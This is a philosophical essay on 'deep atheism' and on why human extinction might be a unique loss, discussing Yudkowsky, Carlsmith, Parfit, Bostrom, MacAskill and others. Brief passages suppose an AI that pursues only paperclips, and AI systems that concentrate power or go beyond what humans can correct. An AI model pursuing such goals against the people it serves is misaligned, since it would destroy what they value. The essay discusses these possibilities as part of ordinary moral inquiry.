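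His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a universe that runs on a few mathematical rules, like those of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours. If the rules lead to creatures who suffer horribly, nothing prevents it, because the rules contain no exception for things that are too terrible. Yudkowsky thinks our universe is like this. He recalls that he once assumed human extinction wasn't allowed.

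Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning as a claim about what to expect before looking at the evidence. If a perfect God made everything, then anything real is probably good somehow, even when nobody can see how. Without such a God, being good is one of the many ways a thing could be. On Yudkowsky's view, most arrangements of atoms are neither good nor bad, just as most aren't cars. So anyone who trusts a process to produce good results needs evidence about that process.

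Carlsmith points out that how likely a random arrangement is to be good depends on what one thinks is good. If a good arrangement of sand is a sandcastle, shaking a box of sand will almost never produce one. If all that matters is the absence of suffering, almost any arrangement of sand will do. People who care only about suffering therefore have more reason to be optimistic, until they take into account the suffering that actually exists. Evidence soon overrides expectations of this kind. Cars are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of atoms, but we can easily see that they exist.

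The evidence about nature is grim but easy to exaggerate. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred beetles by repeatedly selecting the groups with the smallest populations. According to Yudkowsky, the adults began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than having fewer young. Carlsmith checked the paper and found that, on average, these beetles ate fewer eggs and larvae than unselected beetles did. He found nothing in it about females.

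According to Wade's paper, the averages hide differences between groups. Some groups did become more cannibalistic, but others became less fertile or developed more slowly. This illustrates selection's blindness better than Yudkowsky's version does, because selection produced both gentle and gruesome solutions.

### Whether intelligent beings would agree on what is good

A deep atheist mistrusts intelligence because it can serve any goal. Carlsmith recalls Hume's description of reason as a slave. A clever mind can discover facts, notice conflicts between its aims, and find better ways to achieve them. But on this view, when it gives up an aim on reflection, it does so for the sake of another it already had. The stock example is an artificial intelligence that wants only paperclips and would use any added intelligence only to make more of them.

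Some people who share Nagel's realism about value would expect intelligent beings to end up agreeing about what is good if reasoning can discover it, much as they presumably agree about prime numbers. They would expect the paperclip-maker to change its behavior after reasoning about morality.

Carlsmith answers with a dilemma. If goodness has no influence on what anyone believes, realists have no reason to trust their own moral intuitions, which would then have natural causes unrelated to goodness. If it does have an influence, they should be willing to predict that aliens and advanced AI systems will reach the same moral conclusions as we do. He observes that few realists are confident enough to predict this. Many prefer an intermediate view that any sufficiently intelligent being would know what is good but might not care, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but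 don't.

The position in between may well be true, but it would do little to protect value. For agreement to keep value safe, intelligent beings would have to be motivated by what they learned, and learn it before they had done anything irreversible. They would also have to exist, and a comet could wipe them out whether or not there are moral truths. So even the most optimistic realism removes only the danger that minds will survive but devote themselves to something worthless. Carlsmith thinks realism is probably false, but he is unsure enough to want people to remain able to notice if it is true.

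### The fragility of value

Carlsmith explains how a deep atheist would account for the existence of good things if neither nature nor intelligence tends towards the good. Evolution happened to give human beings a liking for love, friendship and pleasure, in a place where they could find these things. People are also lucky enough to live among others with similar likings. One can put some trust in this source of goodness, but it is local.

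In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that this inheritance would be easy to spoil. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* quotes his claim that human value has several dimensions, and that losing any one of them could make the future worthless. Without boredom, people might replay a single perfect experience for ever. Without a wish for contact with reality, they might spend their lives inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. A future without consciousness could be full of activity that nobody experiences. If Yudkowsky is right, the universe could lose nearly all its value without those responsible recognising the loss as a disaster.

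Katja Grace objects that these are very particular changes. Removing boredom altogether is drastic, and it doesn't follow that making people slightly harder to bore would be a catastrophe. But Yudkowsky sometimes suggests that nearly any small error in a description of what is worthwhile would ruin the result.

The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found concerns what happens when someone pursues an almost-right goal with enormous power. Sweetness is a fairly good guide to nourishment when choosing between fruits, but a chemist who searches all possible substances for the sweetest will find one that is thousands of times sweeter than sugar and provides no nourishment. Similarly, someone whose goal resembles ours in everyday life might pursue something pointless once they can rearrange galaxies. Writers on AI call this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says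 that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

The argument requires somebody to have that much power. If many groups pursue different goals and none dominates, small errors do limited damage. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably concentrate power to that degree, but this is a forecast about technology and doesn't follow from any claim about value.

Carlsmith then asks why the argument should apply only to machines. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's standards their ideal future is worth almost nothing. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, and a negative utilitarian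 might prefer to leave it empty.

Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to doubt that all human beings would agree if they reflected for long enough. Someone with a false belief about how strong a bridge is may learn of the mistake when the bridge collapses, but nothing comparable happens to someone with the wrong aims. He makes this point about AI systems, and Carlsmith can't see why it wouldn't apply to people too.

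Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that nobody could trust anyone else with the future. They couldn't even trust themselves for long, because watching a documentary or having indigestion might slightly change what they care about. Carlsmith doesn't believe this or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

The premise that every slight difference in values would be fatal is too strong. If it were true, someone fit to shape the future might become unfit after reading a novel that slightly changed their values. More plausibly, some differences would be disastrous and many would not, but nobody can reliably tell which are which.

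### From no guarantee to responsibility

Yudkowsky draws a practical conclusion, which Carlsmith quotes in the form of a short verse. It begins "No rescuer hath the rescuer" and ends with "only nothingness above". Carlsmith takes this as a call to responsibility and vigilance. The thought is a natural one, since if nothing else is looking after value, it seems that we had better do it. As an argument, however, it has a gap:

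1. Nothing guarantees that value will last.
2. Therefore, we are responsible for making it last.

To reach the conclusion, we also need to assume that value is in real danger and that our efforts would reduce the danger. Nothing guarantees that there will be bacteria next year, but nobody needs to worry about it. Nothing guarantees that the Andromeda galaxy will last either, but nobody is responsible for it, because nobody can do anything about it. The invented figures below show how much depends on these two assumptions in three cases where nothing guarantees that value will last.

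| Situation | Chance of losing all value if nobody acts | Chance if people act | Reduction in the chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is robust | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| Value is in danger, but people can help | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Value is doomed | Certain | Certain | None |

Russell thought value was doomed in the long run. He still believed people should relieve each other's sorrows in the meantime, so one can have duties to create value without a duty to make it last.

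The argument also needs a moral premise about how bad it would be to lose all value, because facts about what nature protects don't settle that. Someone who holds the equivalence view can agree that all value is in danger and that people could save it, and still deny that it would be wrong to let humanity die out painlessly.

Carlsmith also reports Kaj Sotala's objection that the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify constant vigilance, which uses up resources. If a parent says that something is safe, whether the child should check depends partly on whether the child is likely to judge the danger any better. Carlsmith adds that a person can form beliefs strictly on the evidence and still trust parents, institutions or natural processes that turn out to deserve it. He finds Yudkowsky more convincing on the horror of death than on the incompetence of everyone else.

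People can also be responsible for value even when there is a guarantee. Carlsmith mentions the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who believed in God and still thought that people must stand up to evil. But a guarantee does make it easier to relax. James thought one benefit of religious belief was that it allows people to take "moral holidays".

James argued that our efforts are more likely to succeed if we believe they can. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, he imagines a climber who can escape from a mountain only by a terrible leap. Believing he can make it improves his chances. James thought that, in the same way, believing life is worth living helps to make it so.

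But the climber's belief helps because it steadies his legs. Believing that the other side of the gap would move to meet him might well get him killed. So confidence in our own efforts can help bring about what we hope for, but it gives us no reason to expect nature to cooperate. James did speculate that God might draw strength from human loyalty, in which case faith in an unseen order could help make itself true. He admitted that this was only a "maybe".

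Later in *Pragmatism*, in a passage reprinted in *William James on Pragmatism*, James imagines the world's creator offering people a place in a world "not certain to be saved", which will turn out well only if everyone in it does their best. This comes closest to the case in which value is in danger and people can help. Anyone who accepts has to trust the other people in that world as well as themselves, which may be hard for someone who thinks small differences in values are fatal.

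### Nielsen's optimistic cosmism

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, is more hopeful about what people can do. He agrees that the universe shows no sign of looking after us, but finds it astonishing that physical systems as tiny as human beings can look after themselves. They can do mathematics, discover simple theories that work, and use them to improve their surroundings. It is easy to imagine a universe that nothing inside it could understand or control. Nielsen calls his attitude *optimistic cosmism*.

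As evidence, he points out that several billion people will have enough to eat for most of their lives and live to at least 70. They live in what he calls friendly local enclaves, which depend on things like immune systems, courts and military defence. These work fairly well, though not because the universe wants people to flourish.

This supports the premise that effort can make a difference, and it is compatible with there being no guarantee. It is better evidence about the past than about the future. Nielsen concedes that people could only find themselves in a universe friendly enough to have produced them. They would notice their good fortune even if it were about to end.

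The abilities that Nielsen celebrates are also dangerous. He is troubled by Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which he describes roughly as the idea that many civilisations will come across a technology that destroys them. If this happens to all or most civilisations, the enclaves are temporary, because the knowledge that built them eventually destroys them. Nielsen regards this as a form of deep atheism, and says that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism.

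### Anger, trust and love

It may seem odd to mistrust nature, since trust and mistrust are attitudes people have toward one another. Someone who feels let down by the universe seems to be treating it as the God they don't believe in. Trisel (2019), in *Why the Indifference of the Universe Is Irrelevant to Life's Meaning*, compares this with Mary being angry with Joan for ignoring her when Joan is in a coma. The universe can't care about anybody, so there is nothing to resent.

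Trisel adds that people might be no better off if the universe did have preferences. Those preferences could be foolish or cruel, and people would still have to work out for themselves whether to follow them.

This seems right about anger, but deep atheism doesn't require anger. For Carlsmith, trustworthiness is roughly whether something "can be counted on to end up good", and we can similarly ask whether the ice on a pond can be counted on to hold. Trisel says we needn't be bothered by the universe's indifference, since we aren't bothered by that of our homes, but we would be very bothered to learn that the roof was about to fall in.

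Deep atheists often use stronger language than this. Yudkowsky writes like an orphan, and Carlsmith calls Nature a terrible mother who eats her babies. Nielsen doubts that "friendly" and "hostile" are the right words for a universe, since friendliness as we know it evolved in mammals and a few other species. He also thinks "atheism" is misleading. After his wife's death, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis wondered whether God might be evil, an extreme mistrust that depended on his still believing in God. Deep atheism is much harder to dispute when stated without the metaphors, as the claim that nothing makes things turn out well *because* that would be good. It follows that we have to check which processes actually lead to good results.

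People who mistrust the world can also still love it. In *Loving a world you don't trust*, Carlsmith accepts most of deep atheism but observes that people love many things they don't trust. Parents, for example, love a five-year-old they wouldn't trust with the family's money. He also quotes G. K. Chesterton, who compared the world to a family's fortress and wrote that "the more miserable it is the less we should leave it".

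This explains why someone might fight for a world they think is full of horrors, but it isn't a reason to think that every world is worth fighting for. Carlsmith agrees that loyalty has limits. He thinks that if the world were a hell, the right thing to do would be to destroy it.

Carlsmith ends by objecting that deep atheists sometimes talk as if they stood outside the universe, judging it. People are part of the universe, so if they choose to be just and gentle, the universe becomes to that extent more just and gentle. Kahane likewise says that responsiveness to value isn't completely absent from the universe, because we exist. But he adds that we occupy only a tiny part of the universe and that our record so far is embarrassingly modest. If no other beings respond to value, then our modest response is all there is, and it would end with us.

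## A unique loss because of the future it would cut off

If nothing in nature protects value, whatever ended with humanity might never come back. The best-known argument that this would be a unique loss is about the people who would never live. Almost everyone who could ever exist has yet to be born, so the deaths in the final catastrophe might be only a tiny part of the loss. This version of the further-loss view usually assumes that extra happy lives make the world better, that the future would be good on balance, and that humanity would last a long time if it survived the present dangers.

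### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, each worse than the one before. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the smaller war, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because extinction would also cut off humanity's future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If its whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

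To put numbers on the comparison, suppose 8 billion people are alive now, and that the population later settles at 1 billion, with or without the smaller war, and stays there for a billion years. If people live for 100 years, that means 10 million births a year and 10¹⁶ lives in total. Suppose also that the survivors of the smaller war take 1,000 years to recover.

| Difference | Deaths | Future lives lost |
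|---|---|---|
| Between peace and killing 99% | 7.92 billion | At most 10 billion |
| Between killing 99% and killing everyone | 80 million | About 10¹⁶ |

If every life counts equally, the second difference is more than 500,000 times as large as the first. On the same assumptions, about 1,800 years of survival after the recovery, rather than a billion, would be enough to make the second difference greater.

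But the calculation assumes that the survivors would recover. Suppose peace would certainly lead to the long future, while the survivors of the smaller war would have a 30% chance of reaching it. The smaller war would then destroy 70% of the future's expected value, and killing the remaining people would destroy the other 30%. So someone can agree with Parfit about the value of the future and still disagree with him about which difference is greater.

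Parfit wrote that two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness, as Sidgwick did when he called the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and values the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would find extinction terrible because the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

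The second group doesn't need the total view. It also can't appeal directly to the 10¹⁶ lives, because a billion years of repeating old achievements would add little. If the greatest music has already been written, then on this group's view extinction would be a much smaller loss to music than Parfit suggests.

### How people answer the question

Parfit was right about how most people would answer his question. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of it to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between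 the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted anyone who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Some participants saw a changed version of the question. In one version the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last described that future as a utopia, without war, crime or depression. This is how many found extinction uniquely bad:

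| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

An *existential risk* is a risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's potential. The samples contained 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people. In the first three, every change made a statistically significant difference except sterilisation in the United States.

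Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. That is probably part of the explanation, since the reminder about the future doubled the percentage in both countries. But it can't be the whole explanation, because half of the British participants and most of the Americans who read the reminder still thought the first difference was greater.

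The jump in the utopia version is harder to interpret. People who saw that version read about a happy future, but they also read that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these details could have changed their answers. The percentages also leave out everyone who gave an unexpected ranking, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the standard version.

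The American and student samples were replications by the same team. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) later asked people in the United States and China about extinction more generally, without repeating the three-outcome question. In each of its three surveys, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, which sound more like the concerns of Parfit's second group than his first.

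Whether people agreed with utilitarians that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority depended on the question. In one survey, 63% of Americans agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when Americans in another survey ranked eight social issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, just behind law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% to become society's highest priority. A short course in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size didn't change people's priorities. Parfit's defenders therefore can't claim to be spelling out what everyone already believes, though these findings don't show that he was wrong about value.

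### How many lives there could be

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives comes from Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and it is the smallest of his three estimates:

| Who lives, and where | Main assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | One planet for every 1,000 stars supports 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10³⁴ years of life |
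| Minds running on computers | Each star powers 10⁴² operations a second for 5 billion years, and a mind needs 10¹⁷ | 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives |

On the last set of assumptions, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. Bostrom says that an error of a few orders of magnitude in the number of habitable planets would hardly matter, which is true when the totals are this large. But if computer simulations of brains feel nothing, then on many views none of the minds in the last estimate would have lives of value. The larger estimates also assume that nobody else has already settled those stars.

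*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed in settling space. It considers only our local supercluster of galaxies, with about 10¹³ stars and room for 10 billion people around each. Every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1% of the time available. Reducing the risk of never settling the supercluster by one percentage point would be worth more than avoiding that delay.

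Toby Ord's version, as Mogensen (2023) reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that nuclear weapons and other technologies have now given people the power to destroy themselves before they have the wisdom to handle it. Ord calls the resulting level of risk "unsustainable", so this period can last only a few centuries before it ends in safety or extinction. If it ends in safety, all of history so far could be only the start of human history.

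### Whether survival would last

Ord's claim matters because humanity can't count on a billion years just by getting through this century. Bostrom says that people who have studied the question typically put existential risk this century at 10 to 20%. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction in this century and in every later one. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average:

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

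With 1 billion lives per century, the expected future contains 4 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. This is fewer than would die in the smaller of Parfit's wars, so even someone who holds the total view should then say that the difference between peace and that war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

Suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. Humanity is then certain to survive this century and can expect four more after it, so its expected future rises from four centuries to five. That would be a great achievement, but the extra century is worth only about a billion lives. If 10¹⁶ lives had been at stake, removing a 20% risk would have been worth 2 × 10¹⁵ lives, or two million times as many.

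For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk of extinction would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century. It might fall that far if people spread to other planets or learn to control dangerous technologies. The astronomical estimates depend on a forecast that the risk will become very low, and believing that the world is very dangerous now doesn't support that forecast.

A related objection is that whatever killed us would probably have killed us slightly later anyway, so no particular extinction could be a great loss. Mogensen answers with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman steps in front of a bus and dies. If the crash had been slightly less violent, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later. Nobody thinks she lost only a few weeks of life, because we compare her death with a life in which the bus never hit her. Similarly,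 we should compare an extinction with a future that lacks whatever caused it. That seems right, but the woman would still have faced life's other dangers, and so would humanity.

### Whether possible people count

The 10¹⁶ good lives that never happen are an enormous loss on the total view but no loss on a person-affecting one. Bostrom worked out what would remain of his argument if a person-affecting view were right. Sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the 6 billion people then alive. Preventing it would be very important, but in the same league as fighting poverty and disease. (He added that if people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance safety against getting there in time.)

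Parfit was not satisfied with either view. He argued that a person-affecting principle can't explain what is wrong with reckless policies that also change who is born, since the people who suffer from them would otherwise never have existed. But the total view implies that, for any population of billions of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. He hoped that someone would find a "Theory X" that avoided both problems, but admitted that he had failed to. In a later paper, he allowed that we may doubt whether it is in itself better for more people to exist. So he was more confident in his verdict on the three outcomes than in any theory that would explain it. This isn't irrational, since people can be surer that torture is wrong than of any theory of why it is.

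Many people hold a view in between, called the *procreation asymmetry*. They think that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but that adding a happy life doesn't make it better. This seems to favour extinction, because some future people will be miserable and the happy ones won't make up for them. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow, using examples like this one, where the numbers stand for well-being over a lifetime:

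| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B only adds a life worth living to A, so on the asymmetry B is no worse than A. C is better than B, because it has more well-being and shares it equally. So C is not worse than A. If it were, A would also be better than B, which contradicts the first step. Yet compared with A, C makes Afryea worse off and adds only a supposedly neutral life, so that life has cancelled out her loss. In the same way, the lives of happy future people could cancel out the badness of miserable ones, so the asymmetry doesn't automatically recommend extinction.

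Neutral lives can cancel out good things too. Suppose Afryea has 6 and Beom-seok has 1. Giving each of them 5 would be better, but even that would be no better than A. So moving from A to 6 and 1 isn't an improvement either, although Afryea gains from it. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore struggle to call survival better than extinction, even if humanity has some value of its own that survival would preserve.

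### Whether the future would be good

On the total view, extinction is a loss only if the future would contain more good than bad. Suppose that a surviving humanity has a 60% chance of producing the equivalent of 10¹⁶ good lives and a 40% chance of producing the equivalent of 10¹⁶ equally bad ones. The expected value of survival is then 2 × 10¹⁵ good lives. If we swap the probabilities, the expected value is equally large but negative. Increasing the number of lives in both outcomes would make the expected value larger in either case, but wouldn't change whether it is positive or negative.

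Mogensen notes that even optimists are cautious about this. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Ord describes his vision as "potential, not prophecy". A pessimist could agree that the potential exists but predict that people will waste it. One reason for pessimism is that people treat many animals terribly, and animals have always far outnumbered humans. If conscious computer programs came to exist, people might treat them as tools too. But human extinction wouldn't necessarily end animal suffering. An engineered pandemic would probably spare most species distantly related to humans, so wild animals would go on suffering, with no humans left who might one day help them.

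Uncertainty may itself be a reason to survive, since only survivors can change their minds. Bostrom suggests that humanity should ideally keep the ability to end its own existence, in the unlikely event that it decided to after long deliberation. That ability would help future people who were wise but unlucky, though it wouldn't help the victims of a cruel regime whose rulers enjoyed their own lives.

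The philosopher Owen Clifton has a different objection, which applies even when happiness outweighs suffering. In an abstract on a Queen's University web page, he observes that losing our future would matter terribly if it were going to be a utopia, but not if it were going to be a dystopia. Yet a dystopia could contain more total happiness. For example:

- **Utopia:** 10 billion people × 90 units of well-being each = 900 billion
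- **Dystopia:** 10 trillion people × 1 unit each = 10 trillion

On the total view, losing this dystopia would be about eleven times as bad as losing the utopia. Lives can be barely worth living under a brutal government, so a world where everyone's life is worth living can still be a dystopia, though a defender of the view could deny this. It is hard to believe that the main thing wrong with ending such a world would be the lost happiness of its unborn subjects.

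One could answer Clifton by counting only well-being above some minimum. If the minimum is 5, the utopia is worth 850 billion and the dystopia minus 40 trillion. But then adding a person whose life is barely worth living makes the world worse. Whether extinction would be a loss also depends on the minimum, and nobody knows how to set it.

Clifton's judgement about utopias fits the answers people gave Schubert and colleagues. Extinction seemed uniquely bad to many more of them when it would prevent a utopia, so the quality of the future evidently matters to people. The total view can count quality, but it also implies that enough mediocre lives would outweigh any amount of quality.

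### Tiny chances of saving a vast future

If the future could hold enough lives, even a minute chance of saving it seems to outweigh everything else. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

He then takes the estimate of 10⁵² lives, gives it only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom gives 10²⁰, but his assumptions imply 10³⁰.) On this reasoning, someone who could certainly save a billion people ought to let them die for a practically non-existent chance of preventing extinction.

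That is very hard to accept, and Bostrom concedes that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems for this kind of ethics. But the objection is to a way of making decisions, and Parfit's comparison involves no chances. We can think that extinction would be by far the worst of his three outcomes without basing our decisions on a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

The problem with ignoring chances below a certain size is that many very small effects can add up to a large one. If a million people each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they reduce it by about one in a thousand, but none of them would act if each ignored such a small contribution. Parfit thought that ignoring such contributions was a common moral mistake. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom makes no perceptible difference to any victim's pain, though together they cause agony.

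A better answer is that nobody can estimate such chances. A project that might lower the risk by 10⁻²⁰ might just as easily raise it by the same amount, and if the two are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake. People need some evidence that an action helps more than it harms. They may well have such evidence for nuclear arms control. If the total risk is 10% or more, the case for reducing it doesn't depend on minute probabilities.

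### How much survival alone would secure

The philosopher William MacAskill agrees that extinction would be a huge loss but doubts that preventing it would secure most of what the future could offer. He makes the case in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first in a series of essays. A supplement to the series, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), uses a simple model:

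value of the future = chance of surviving × value if we survive

MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of surviving this century and a future that is 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. He says these numbers are close to his own views.

| | Calculation | Share of the best possible value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 × 0.1 | 8% | – |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 × 0.1 | 10% | 2 points |
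| Survivors achieve the best future | 0.8 × 1 | 80% | 72 points |

If the chance of survival is 80% and the future would be 10% as good as the best possible one, making the future as good as possible would do 36 times as much good as removing every risk to survival. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as removing those risks. With a 99% chance of survival and a future only 1% as good as the best, the ratio would be almost 10,000.

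This doesn't tell us which problem to work on, because improving the distant future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two problems are of roughly similar priority. The 10% is also very uncertain. In Forethought's essay, he suggests that a future most people would call a utopia might be only slightly better than today's world, compared with the best feasible future. Someone who thinks that value levels off once everybody is free, healthy and happy would consider that utopia nearly as good as the best feasible future, so on their view survival would secure far more value.

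But if MacAskill is roughly right, we can ask Parfit's question about three outcomes: the best feasible future (100), the future we should expect if we survive (10), and extinction (0). The difference between the first two is nine times the difference between the last two. Extinction would still destroy a future worth vastly more than all of history so far, but people could lose even more by surviving and falling far short of the best feasible future.

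## A unique loss because of what humanity or reason is

Parfit and MacAskill measure how bad extinction would be by the good future it would prevent. Many philosophers deny that extra happy lives make the world better, but still think it would be terrible for humanity to die out. Some say that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, much as a great painting is. Others appeal to work that people have begun but not finished, to the sacrifices of the dead, or to the ways our own lives depend on people not yet born.

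### Preserving humanity for its own sake

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick rejects the argument that humanity should survive so that more happy people can live. He thinks it matters how well people's lives go if they exist, but that this is no reason to create them. Suppose a couple could have either a child whose lifetime well-being would be 3 or a different child whose well-being would be 5. Frick would call the second outcome better, because the people who exist in it fare better. It doesn't follow that having either child is better than having none.

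The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that supposedly neutral lives are "greedy", since they can cancel out other goods and harms, as in Mogensen's examples. Frick replies that a plausible version of the view needn't rule this out.

He argues instead that humanity has final value, as natural wonders, works of art and cultures do. The proper response to such things is to want them to last, which isn't the same as wanting more of them. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx wants it to survive but doesn't want a second one. Similarly, someone who cares about humanity needn't want the largest possible population.

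Frick's view and the total view differ on whether it matters when people live. Suppose that 10 trillion equally happy people will exist. They could live a billion at a time over 10,000 generations, or all in a single generation, after which humanity would end. The total view gives no reason to prefer the first option. Frick's view does, because humanity would last much longer that way, and most people would probably agree with him.

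Frick locates humanity's special value in its capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and science, and in its sense of history. But he takes no stand on how strong our reasons to preserve it are. If tigers and rainforests also have final value, losing humanity would be the same general kind of loss as losing them, though presumably a far greater one. We can't tell from Frick's argument alone how much greater it would be.

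Another question is whether humanity is the sort of thing that ought to last. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that people can enjoy a concert properly without wanting it to go on for ever. Frick accepts this, and limits his claim to things that can survive for a long time if people look after them, such as persons, languages and species. But the fact that something can last doesn't settle whether it should, just as television series can run for decades but some of the best stop after two seasons.

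### What would have to survive

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, objects that it is unclear what Frick wants to preserve. If he means humanity, there is only one of it, so the question of wanting more doesn't arise. If he means individual humans, we could cherish the ones we have without creating new ones, and humanity would die out with them. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this.

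Her own comparison with a forest seems to give Frick a reply. Caring about a forest doesn't commit anyone to planting other forests, but somebody has to replace the trees that die. Frick can therefore say that humanity needs new members without saying that it needs as many as possible, though he still has to explain what they would be members of.

The simplest answer is the species *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which the species survives but many people would feel that humanity had not:

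- **Last Man Standing:** a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population.
- **The Stupid Virus:** an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science.
- **Hell on Earth:** everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government.

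Frick imagines each generation starting from scratch, without knowing that any earlier one existed. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be gone.

Another answer is that humanity consists of flourishing and certain abilities and achievements, whatever kind of being has them. Toby Ord comes close to this when he says that "humanity", as he uses the word, should cover any new moral agents we might give rise to. Finneron-Burns prefers to combine the two answers, so that humanity exists only where human beings reason, have a culture and flourish.

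Here is whether humanity survives on each definition:

| What happens | The species | Reason, culture and flourishing | Human beings with all of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | Yes | No | No |
| The Stupid Virus | Yes | No | No |
| Hell on Earth | Yes | No | No |
| Flourishing machines replace humans | No | Yes | No |

Anyone who chooses the last column needs to explain why human bodies matter if something else could do everything humans do. Finneron-Burns borrows Bernard Williams's answer that it might not matter from the point of view of the cosmos but does matter to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This makes the end of humanity a bit like the death of one's own family. The loss is real and nothing else can replace what is lost, but an alien who didn't share our grief wouldn't be making a mistake.

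Her definition also looks too demanding. She counts Last Man Standing as the end of humanity partly because two people couldn't continue scientific or cultural progress. But people made very little such progress for most of the past 300,000 years, and it would be strange to say that humanity didn't exist then.

It would be just as strange to say that humanity had gone extinct if the Stupid Virus wore off after fifty years. People in Hell on Earth might overthrow their government. Calling all of these cases "extinction" obscures the fact that some of them might be reversible. It seems clearer to use the word only for the loss of the species and ask separately what else has been lost.

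### Whether the value of reason explains the loss

If the Stupid Virus would be almost as bad as extinction, perhaps what matters is *rational activity*, which roughly means thinking things through and acting for reasons. This idea appeals to some people who don't want to base the case for survival on the sum of happiness. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Owen Clifton (2025) considers the view that postponing extinction matters if it keeps rational activity going. He concludes, with regret, that the objections to the utilitarian view also apply to this one, and are harder to answer here.

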